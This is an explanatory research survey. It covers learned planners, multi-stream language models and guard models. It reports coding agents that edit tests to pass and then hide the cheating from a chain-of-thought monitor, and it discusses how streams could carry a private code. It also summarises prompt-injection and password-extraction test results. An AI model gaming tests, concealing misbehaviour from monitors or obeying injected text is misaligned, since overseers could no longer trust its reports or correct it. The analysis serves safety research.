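The 2022 design also leaves ways to bypass the fixed intrinsic cost. This cost is a weighted sum of terms, and a configurator module sets the weights to suit the task. If the configurator sets a term's weight to zero, the term has no effect, even though the term itself cannot change. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open problems.

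The cost module takes learned states as input, just as the rule layer takes learned symbols. If the world model doesn't predict the broken vase, the module assigns the plan a cost of 10. LeCun's design also allows the cost's error signal to flow back into perception and the world model, for learning as well as planning. If engineers trained perception on that signal alone, perception could stop representing vases, because that would lower the cost. LeCun mainly wants to train the world model to predict what happens next, which would discourage this. The protection then comes from the choice of training signal, not from the fixed cost module.

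### What MuZero's loss asks for

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a planner whose learned parts train together on the task. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up the program.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, h | Past observations | Hidden state s⁰ |
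| Dynamics, g | Hidden state sᵏ⁻¹ and an action | Reward rᵏ and next hidden state sᵏ |
| Prediction, f | Hidden state sᵏ | Move probabilities pᵏ and value vᵏ |

The value is the expected sum of future rewards. To choose a move, MuZero applies g repeatedly to imagine sequences of moves, and a tree search explores the promising ones. In training, the program takes a stretch of real play, runs the model for K steps along the moves actually made, and minimizes

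ℓ = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the steps from 0 to K, which was 5 in the experiments. The first term compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u. The second compares the value v with a target z, which is the final result in board games and a mixture of real rewards and search estimates in Atari games. The third compares the move probabilities p with the probabilities π produced by the search. The last term penalizes large weights θ.

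No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the real board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the model's transitions have no target of their own. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that if engineers train the representation, the model and the planner separately, the agent can't adapt its model to planning, and modeling errors may compound.

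*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyzes MuZero in terms of value equivalence. A value-equivalent model must give the right values for a chosen set of policies (ways of choosing actions), but it need not otherwise resemble the world. For example, if a red door and a blue door both lead to 10 points, the model may represent them as the same door. If a designer later adds a penalty for opening blue doors, the model's hidden state may not contain the color that the penalty depends on.

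MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the about 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulated sequences.

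### Where the learned model fails

The loss only covers moves that the agent made during training, so the model can be wrong about other moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how wrong the model was in 30 agents trained to balance a pole, 30 trained to land a spacecraft and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

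The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were nearly perfect one or a few steps ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps. A test of every possible sequence of eight actions (four in the spacecraft task and Breakout) showed that the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted the resulting rewards. Models from early in training also gave poor estimates of how well the same agents' later, better policies would perform, except in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

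This matters because a planner's search has to recognize good plans that the agent has never tried. He and colleagues tested this by removing the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. This "free search" worked to some extent on the pole task, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely on the other two tasks.

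With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network in the first two tasks but not in Breakout. The guidance made the search faster and kept it among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. This probably explains why search did so well in Go, where MuZero trained on very many games and the policy network also guided the search.

The three tasks are small, and the complete MuZero, with its value network, did gain substantially from planning on all of them. The experiments also changed the policy and not the goal, so they did not directly test whether the model could be used to plan for a new goal. But a new goal would usually call for a new policy, and the model is unreliable for new policies.

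### Planners and executors made of language models

Language agents often divide a task between a planner, which writes subgoals, and an executor, which clicks, types or calls tools. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), developers most often train only the coordinating model and freeze the others. This takes the least compute and makes it easiest to tell which model's actions led to the reward.

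*Planner Matters!* (2026) compared this approach with joint training on web tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Training | Amazon | Maps | Courses | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only, executor frozen | 68.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% |
| Both, with shared weights | 48.8% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 13.3% |

The paper attributes the worse results of joint training to "role confusion", because one set of weights had to learn both long-term planning and precise clicking. Since the jointly trained planner and executor were a single network, the experiment doesn't show how two separate networks would do if they trained together. The percentages are consistent with about 41 to 45 tasks per site, so joint training's lead on courses probably amounts to two tasks, while its deficits on Amazon and recipes amount to seven or eight.

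Separate agents can also lose their division of labor. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found that when language agents are trained together to reason, one can become "lazy" and leave most of the work to the other. The paper traced the problem to the training loss and reduced it by measuring how much each contribution influenced the result and by rewarding agents for restarting their reasoning.

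*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) trains the planner and the executor in turns, freezing one while the other learns, and argues that no turn can lower the expected reward. This doesn't guarantee that each part learns its intended role. In the two-number system described earlier, where a and b should be 2 and 3, training in turns from a = b = 1 first moves a to 6, which makes the product correct, so b never changes. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that rewards fell for a while during training and speculates that the planner was adjusting its plans to what the executor could do. If so, some of what the planner learned was specific to its executor, and swapping in a different one could make its plans worse.

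### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Even if a cost module stays fixed and separate, a search can exploit its errors. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The search picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. Each error has a 0.9938 probability of staying below 2.5 standard deviations, so the probability that all 100 do is 0.9938¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. The average largest error grows slowly with the number of plans.

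| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

In this example, the chosen plan turns out worse than its score, but the error does no harm because the plan is as good as any other. Searching more becomes harmful when the scorer makes larger errors on bad plans, which is likely if bad plans are also unfamiliar. Suppose 99% of plans have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are unfamiliar plans with a true value of −5 and errors with a standard deviation of 5.

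| Plans compared | Best ordinary plan appears to be worth | Best strange plan appears to be worth | Chance of picking a strange plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | −5 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 98% |

The larger search examines a hundred times as many plans and nearly always picks a bad one.

A planner's world model therefore has to be accurate even on plans that nobody would normally try. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) studies models that predict an abstract representation of the next observation, the kind LeCun recommends. For a single step, it proves that the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most

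2c₀ · maxₐ √R(a)

where R(a) is the model's prediction error for action a and c₀ is a constant. The bound depends on the worst action, not the average one. There is a factor of 2 because the model may overrate the chosen action and also underrate the best one. For a plan of T steps, the bound is about T times as large.

Researchers have seen this exploitation in practice. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested released world models with two common search methods that sample many plans and concentrate on the best. The searches sometimes returned adversarial plans, which score well only because of the model's errors, and the models couldn't detect them. Limiting the actions to a normal range removed only some of these plans.

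Byrnes applies the argument to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Nobody can write a formula for human joy or pain, so engineers would probably train a network on scenes that people have rated, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits videos of happy people and finds that certain textures sharply raise the frozen network's score. The critic has the same weakness, since an inventive planner will consider plans unlike anything the critic has learned from. Byrnes admits to guessing how LeCun would build the cost, and the scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only a capable search and a scorer with errors, which existing planners already have.

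Evidence from robot control is more mixed. Agents in the TD-MPC family plan a few steps ahead and use a learned value estimate for everything after that. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that these estimates were persistently too high. The planner collects the training data, so the data don't cover the actions that the learned policy would take, and errors about those actions go uncorrected. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, found that a newer version, TD-MPC2, underestimated values, and that planning during training reduced the errors.

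*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) offers a likely reason for the low values. The values describe how well the policy network would do on its own, and in hard tasks it does worse than the planner. These findings don't contradict the selection effect, because scores can be too low for plans in general while the chosen plan's score is still too high relative to the others. The findings also show that the planner's own experience can correct some of the errors.

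### Limiting what the search can exploit

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. In the example with 10,000 plans, subtracting two standard deviations of each plan's error reduces the best ordinary plan to about 1.9 and the best strange plan to −2.5, so the search picks an ordinary one. This works only if the system estimates larger errors for the strange plans. If it uses a standard deviation of 1 for every plan, it subtracts 2 from all of them and the search still picks a strange one.

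Other remedies keep the search close to the kinds of plans in the training data. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* lists several, including penalizing plans that a network trained on real behavior cannot reproduce well and training the world model further on adversarial plans. MuZero's policy network has a similar effect. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models are better at comparing plans from another source than at finding plans through optimization. A planner that uses its world model only for comparison can choose only from the plans that the other source proposes.

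These limits reduce one of the main advantages of planning. LeCun wants planners because they can handle a new situation without training for it, but a new situation may require an unusual plan, and a search that stays near familiar behavior is less likely to find one. Some tasks may still lose little from a shorter search. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Palenicek and colleagues in which predicting further ahead brought diminishing gains even with a perfect model.

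Freezing the cost function stops training from weakening it, but doesn't stop a search from exploiting it. A search can exploit even a cost function written in ordinary code, because the code can read the current battery level from a sensor but has to score a plan using the level that the world model predicts. Replanning after every step limits the damage, because the robot soon detects that its battery is draining faster than predicted, but this doesn't help if the first step is irreversible. A shield avoids the problem only where it can judge an action without relying on a learned prediction.

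### Planning without a planner

Giving a system a separate planner also doesn't ensure that all its planning happens there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no separate world model or search. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

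The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, which update three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to make predictions from a square's 32 numbers. One kind predicted whether the agent would next step onto the square, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 weights (32 for each of five possible answers), so it could hardly work out the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the puzzle directly.

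The answers for the whole grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plans. They built 200 puzzles where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.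 As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Walking route | Random control | Box route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns' results varied widely, but they succeeded fairly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The probes' patterns still did much better in every layer. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

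The design probably made planning easy to learn, because each square has its own place in the network and the layers run repeatedly. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an agent of any kind would learn to plan in any environment. Even so, this agent had no part labeled "planner", so an engineer who inspected only parts with that label would have missed its planning.

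LeCun's design deliberately trains a policy network to copy the actions that the agent's search finds, because searching is slow. The agent can then act directly from perception, without running the world model or computing the cost. MuZero's policy network learned something similar and played Atari games well with almost no search. When an agent acts this way, the fixed cost influences its actions only through earlier training, so the safety of those actions depends on how well the policy network generalizes. Engineers could check each action against the cost before the agent carries it out, but they would have to run the world model again and lose some of the speed.

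## Parallel streams of text inside one language model

The Sokoban agent planned without a part set aside for planning. A chat model similarly uses one network to read instructions and documents, reason, and answer. Some researchers have tried to separate these roles inside the network by giving each kind of text its own stream.

### One sequence for everything

An ordinary chat program joins the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents and the model's own reasoning into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each part begins. The model reads this sequence using attention. For each token, it scores the tokens it can read, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, but the model can still read all earlier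 text, whatever its source.

A sentence on a web page can therefore influence the answer through the same mechanism as the developer's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, text that should only serve as data changes what the model does. Role markers offer limited protection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a passage's style conflicts with its role markers, style has more influence on the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

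### A label for each stream

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, trained models to read and write several streams of text at once. The text forms a table with one column per stream and one row per time step. In each forward pass, the model fills the next slot in each output column with a token or leaves it empty. It can therefore write reasoning while the user is still typing, and can interrupt the user.

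The main benefit of parallel streams is speed. On a logic test, a 4-billion-parameter model with a separate stream for checking its solution finished about 41% sooner than one that checked afterwards, with about the same accuracy. On competition mathematics, the checking stream raised accuracy slightly, but Su and colleagues found it mostly corrected the format of answers, not the reasoning.

The model recognizes a stream by a learned vector, called a stream embedding, that it adds to every token in that stream:

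x(h,t) = Embed(y) + e(h)

Here y is the token in row t of stream h, Embed(y) is the vector that normally represents this token, and e(h) is the stream's own vector. The word "delete" therefore has a different input vector in the system stream than in the user stream. Users cannot type anything that gives their text another stream's vector, because the application chooses the stream. Token positions also start from zero in each stream.

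A mask determines which tokens can read which others. A token in row t of stream h can read a token in row τ of stream h′ if

M = 1, which holds whenever τ < t

The streams h and h′ don't appear in this condition. With three streams, a token in row 10 can read 27 earlier tokens, nine from its own stream and 18 from the other two. All streams share weights. In the largest model, some layers process each stream separately, but the attention layers connect them all.

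The format therefore labels sources without isolating them. Su and colleagues' mask lets the answer stream read all earlier user text and does not give the system stream priority, although they write that malicious user text "structurally cannot override system-level instructions". In an ordinary chat, the system prompt comes first, so the causal mask prevents it from reading untrusted text that comes later, as Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need*. But if the system and user streams arrive side by side, later system tokens can read earlier user tokens, which can give untrusted text a new way to influence the model.

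Other parallel designs do hide text from some parts of the process.

| Design | What a new token can read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Everything earlier in the sequence |
| Multi-stream model | All earlier rows of every stream |
| StreamingThinker | Earlier reasoning and the input that has arrived |
| Multiverse | The shared beginning and its own branch, until the branches merge |

StreamingThinker (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let a model reason while it reads. It restricts only timing, because the model can read each sentence once it arrives. Multiverse isolates its branches for longer, until they merge, so if two branches check the same calculation, neither can copy the other's mistake before then. They may still make the same mistake independently, because they share the same weights.

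### Fewer successful injections

For the security tests, Su and colleagues used separate streams for the system prompt, the user input and the answer. The attacks came through the user stream. The comparison models learned from the same examples joined into a single stream. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Model | One stream | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 54.8% |
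| TensorTrust | Qwen3-4B | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| StruQ-ID | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 42.2% |
| StruQ-ID | Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Gandalf | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Gandalf | Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 95.7% |

In TensorTrust, the model must grant access only to someone who gives the right code. StruQ-ID adds an unrelated instruction after the data the model should process. Separate streams helped considerably on both tests without making the models much worse at following legitimate instructions. On a test of that ability, the smaller model's score rose from 51.8% to 60.2%, while the larger model's fell by half a point.

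In Gandalf, the model has to keep a password secret. Separate streams stopped only about two more of the 140 attempts to extract it from Qwen2.5-7B. Su and colleagues attribute this small gain to attackers being free to keep trying, but they used a fixed set of attempts. A simpler explanation is that the answer stream can read the password, and the model can't tell whether an answer would reveal it just from knowing that the request came from the user.

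### Whether the architecture caused the improvement

Su and colleagues say that any safety gain comes "entirely from the architecture". They have good reasons to credit it, because both versions started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same examples for the same number of steps, and received no training against attacks. The content of the examples therefore can't explain the difference.

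But the new format also changes when the model answers. The examples taught it to begin with a phrase such as "Let me start helping you with that" after seeing only the first few words of the request. In StruQ-ID, the planted instruction comes last, so the multi-stream model may already be partway through the real task when that instruction arrives, while the single-stream model reads the whole input before answering. Testing a multi-stream model that also waited for the whole input would show how much of the gain comes from starting early. Another test could use the same vector for every stream to measure the effect of the labels. Su and colleagues compared several ways of encoding position, but only on ordinary instruction-following.

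In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a label more directly. Their method labels data by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, which turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). Instruction tokens are left unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. When they removed the rotation from the injected words in a trained model and changed nothing else, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often, so the labels caused the difference.

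Zverev and colleagues also tested ISE, an older method that adds a learned vector for each role, much as a stream embedding does. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are given as the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Text markers only | Added vector (ISE) | Rotation (ASIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| StruQ-ID | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Gandalf | 65.4% | 61.8% | 46.4% |

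The added vector helped little. It made instructions and data perfectly distinguishable at the first layer, but in later layers they were about as hard to tell apart as in a model without it. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds a role vector at every layer to strengthen the signal.

The stream embedding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the much larger improvements that Su and colleagues report. Much of the improvement may come from the earlier start, the separate position numbers or a weak comparison model. Su and colleagues describe their comparison model only as a concatenation of the parts. The one in the ASIDE experiments used markers around instructions and data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. It resisted attacks better than theirs on all three tests, and did almost as well on TensorTrust as their multi-stream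 model. The two experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but a stronger comparison model might well have reduced the gain that Su and colleagues found.

### Reducing attention to untrusted text

With labels, training determines how much influence each source has. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the attention weights directly. It gives a set of learned gates to each attention head, which is one of many attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. A gate multiplies the weight that the head gives to one kind of text by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between an instruction and a web page. A gate of 0.1 on the page changes the ratio from 1:1 to 1:0.1, so the instruction gets 91% of the attention and the page 9%. Other heads can still give the page its normal weight, so the model can summarize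 it.

Training changes only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and every head has nine gates, so training adjusts 46,080 numbers.

The results also show that fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. gpt-oss-20b resisted every fixed attack, but when Shilov and colleagues trained attackers to adapt, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time. With the gates, the highest success rate was 10%. An attacker with full access to the model's weights still broke the gated model on half of the examples, although this took about three times as much computation. The tests of multi-stream models used fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks in the table did.

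Methods that change more of the model can also damage its other abilities. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b with ASIDE completed only 10% of the tasks in a tool-use test. On a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 52%, compared with 68% for the original model and 67% for the gated one. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow set of single-turn examples causes such losses. The multi-stream models in the security tests learned from a similar set, but Su and colleagues did not test them on tool use.

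Zhang and colleagues combine source labels with a learned penalty on attention to untrusted text, and report almost no successful attacks. However, in their training examples, they label most of a document as trusted and only the planted instruction as untrusted, and they built one of their main tests the same way. The labels therefore mark the sentence to ignore, and an application that already knew which sentence that was could delete it. For real use, they suggest labeling all outside content as untrusted unless the application has reason to trust it. A model trained to suppress untrusted text might then ignore the document it was supposed to summarize.

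### What one-way attention would add

Can any method of this kind guarantee that injections fail? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it can't if trusted and untrusted text go through the same computation without an enforced barrier. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could identify a text's source from the model's internal state. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

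½ · (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of internal states and 1 if their states never overlap. At TV = 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The proof assumes some overlap in the states that control the model's actions.

Stream embeddings and rotations can remove this overlap at the first layer, but many attacks still succeed. A model can recognize where a sentence came from and still follow instructions in it. Another part of the proof addresses this by arguing that finite training can't certify the right behavior however an input is written. Pant and colleagues exclude hard attention masks and separate encoders from their theorem because these can enforce a barrier.

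In a multi-stream model, a hard mask would add a second condition to the first:

M = 1 only if τ < t and stream h is allowed to read stream h′

If the mask prevents the system stream from reading the user stream, directly or through other streams, the user's text has no influence on the system stream's internal state. This holds for any weights, so training cannot undo it. The mask must block indirect routes too, because the user's text can still influence the system stream if the system stream reads the thinking stream and the thinking stream reads the user stream.

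The answer is harder to protect because it usually has to depend on the untrusted text. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a mask based on trust levels and proves that lower-trust text cannot influence higher-trust text. But generated text takes the lowest trust level of anything it has read, so an answer based on a web page has the same level as the page, and the theorem doesn't protect it from the page. Gupta reports that no attacks succeeded in the tests. However, the mask as printed blocks low-trust text from reading high-trust text, the reverse of what the theorem requires, so it is unclear what the tests measured.

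One-way attention would be more useful for protecting a plan. A planning stream could read the developer's and user's instructions but not the documents, while an answer stream could read everything. A sentence planted in a document then couldn't change the plan, though it could still make the answer depart from it. The plan also couldn't adapt to the documents' contents, so the system couldn't handle requests such as "do what my manager's email asks". Su and colleagues suggest one-way attention for future work but have not tested it.

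### Monitoring eight internal streams

Su and colleagues also trained two models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, to use ten streams. One stream carries the user's input, one carries the visible answer, and eight carry internal thoughts, each with an assigned role such as analysis, skepticism or curiosity. They trained the models on 3,864 conversations that Claude Opus models wrote as tables. Another language model judged the trained models' answers and internal text in three tests, which gave four measures. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

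| Measure | 8B original | 8B streams | 27B original | 27B streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal text notices possible monitoring | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.90 (0.79–0.98) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Only internal text notices it | 0.37 (0.24–0.51) | 0.58 (0.44–0.72) | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) |
| Monitor identifies the type of covert behavior | 0.30 (0.18–0.42) | 0.43 (0.22–0.65) | 0.26 (0.14–0.38) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |
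| Only internal text raises a relevant concern | 0.07 (0.00–0.14) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) | 0.06 (0.00–0.14) | 0.44 (0.30–0.58) |

According to the paper's text, the stream models improved on all four measures, but the second measure fell slightly at 27B, from 0.78 to 0.74. It fell because the model more often mentioned monitoring in both its internal text and its answer, so the drop doesn't mean that the model became harder to monitor. The share of such cases, found by subtracting the second row from the first, rose from 0.12 to 0.22.

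The measure of concerns has the same flaw. On a test question about extreme dieting, for example, a model that considers the risk to the heart but doesn't warn the user scores better than one that gives the warning. The increase from 0.06 to 0.44 is too large to be chance, but it could mean that the internal streams raised more concerns, that the answers mentioned fewer, or both.

The monitor's accuracy is weak evidence too. The two intervals at 27B overlap, and the difference of 0.18 is about twice its standard error if the two sets of results are independent. Su and colleagues compare the scores with random guessing among six labels, which would score 0.17. But 23 of the 50 test items have the label "deceptive compliance", so a monitor that always chose it would score 0.46, slightly more than the 0.44 with the internal streams. The monitor may still have recognized some of the rarer behaviors,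 but the overall accuracy can't show this.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data. In the security tests, both versions learned from the same examples, but here the original models weren't trained on the 3,864 conversations that demonstrated how to write skeptical and self-aware thoughts. An ordinary model trained to write the same thoughts one after another might have produced similar results. Su and colleagues present the improvement as a natural side effect of the architecture, though they don't claim that parallel streams are the only way to make models easier to monitor.

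Isolating the internal streams might make monitoring less useful, because text that the answer stream couldn't read could not influence the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied ordinary reasoning models during reinforcement learning and found that monitorability tended to improve when attention connected the problem, the reasoning and the answer more closely. This is only a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that more attention doesn't necessarily mean the model uses the information.

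### What long reinforcement learning could change

All the multi-stream models learned by imitating examples. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the models are small and had little training compared with commercial systems. Most importantly, they did not test long reinforcement learning, which could change how a model uses its streams.

They argue that training a checking stream alongside the solution, rather than using it to penalize the solution, avoids pressuring the model to hide misbehavior. But rewarding only the answer would still change the internal text, just as it changes a chain of thought. Drori and colleagues, whom they cite, found that supervising only the output can make ordinary chains of thought less transparent.

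Reinforcement learning could silence the skeptical stream if its comments don't improve the score, or lead several streams to take over the same job. The streams could also develop a private code, as the two CycleGAN networks did. They have plenty of room for one, since eight streams of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, can carry up to about 14,000 bits. Neither the mask nor the stream embeddings prevent any of these changes. To test whether separate streams make them less likely, researchers could train a multi-stream model and an ordinary one on the same conversations, then give both the same long reinforcement learning. They could then compare how well a monitor predicts each model's behavior before and after the reinforcement learning.

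## Guard models and what happens when their verdicts enter training

A guard model, or monitor, can read another model's inputs and reasoning as well as its outputs. The monitor in the multi-stream tests only scored text that the models had already written. In a working product, a monitor's verdict usually has consequences, such as blocking an answer, alerting a person or changing the score that another model learns from. If the verdicts are part of the reward, training can adapt the watched model to the monitor's mistakes, even though the monitor has its own weights.

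### Filtering, rewarding and training together

Developers can connect a guard to the model it watches in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the guard's verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Filter at use | Whether an output takes effect |
| Guard's score in the reward | The watched model's weights |
| Joint training | The weights of both models |

A guard that only filters gives the model it monitors nothing to learn from, but its usefulness depends on how often that model misbehaves. Suppose the guard blocks 90% of cheating answers and wrongly blocks 5% of honest ones. If 20% of the answers cheat, about 2.6% of those that pass the guard are cheats. If 99% cheat, 91% of those that pass are cheats, even though the guard's error rates haven't changed.

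Much of the research on guards concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes tests may change the tests. Adding a guard's score to the reward is an obvious way to discourage this.

### When cheating still pays

Suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.6, because the model fails some tasks. Cheating gets 0 if the guard catches it and 1 otherwise, so if the guard catches a cheat with probability p, the average reward for cheating is 1 − p. That is 0.1 when p is 90%, which is less than the reward for honest work, but 0.9 when p is 10%, which is more.

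Training can therefore raise the reward by making the model cheat less or by making its cheats harder to catch. If the model cheats on a share q of its tasks, the expected reward is

R = 0.6 · (1 − q) + (1 − p) · q

The slope for q is 0.4 − p, so training reduces cheating as long as the guard catches more than 40% of cheats. The slope for p is −q, so training also shifts the model toward cheats that the guard misses, as long as the model cheats at all. If training changes p and q equally easily and in very small steps, q² − (p − 0.4)² stays constant, much as a² − b² did for the two multipliers, so the outcome depends on the starting values of p and q.

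| Cheating at the start | Detection at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | Cheating stops, and detection is still at 80% |
| 70% | 90% | Cheating continues, and detection falls to zero |
| 30% | 60% | Cheating continues, and detection falls to zero |

Real training won't change the two quantities equally easily, so the table shows only that the same reward can produce honesty or concealment. In both cases the guard ends up raising almost no alarms, so a developer who only counts alarms can't tell an honest model from one that conceals its cheating.

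### Training against a monitor of reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested both uses of a guard on coding agents. The researchers first used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during its training. That model had found two ways to pass tests without solving the problem, and the researchers could identify both afterwards with a simple text search. A monitor that read only the agent's actions and outputs detected 60% of these cases, while one that also read the chain of thought detected 95%.

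They then trained a less advanced agent on tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the agent often cheated and wrote in its reasoning that it would. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of these cases late in training.

When the reward also required the agent not to trigger the monitor, the agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. The monitor could read the agent's reasoning but not its actions, which would have shown the edited tests, so the result applies only to guards that rely on reasoning text.

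The researchers also compared training against the monitor with using it only as a filter. They gave each agent up to 32 tries to produce a solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the other agent and no more accepted cheats. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheats rose quickly, while the other agent's stayed low.

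The filter also had a drawback. By the middle of training, the agent that had never trained against the monitor cheated so often that it frequently failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts. But returning no solution is an obvious failure, whereas the other agent's accepted cheats looked like successes. These models are now old, and the experiment matters mainly because it measured concealment directly, using a record of cheating that the monitor had no access to.

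### A limit on what reasoning can reveal

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, so monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

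Information theory limits how much reading the reasoning can help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and Y for the property of interest, such as whether the answer cheats. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy, δ, satisfies

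0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the reasoning provides about Y beyond what the prompt provides. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. At 0.005 nats, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. At zero nats, it can't raise accuracy at all, however capable the monitor is.

The bound is much looser when the reasoning carries more information. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and the prompt gives no clue about which ones. A monitor that always answers "honest" is right 80% of the time, and reasoning that always reveals cheating would raise this to 100%, a gain of 20 points. Such reasoning carries 0.5 nats of information about cheating, and the bound for that amount is a gain of 100 points. The formula is therefore most useful for identifying cases where the reasoning carries too little information to help a monitor much.

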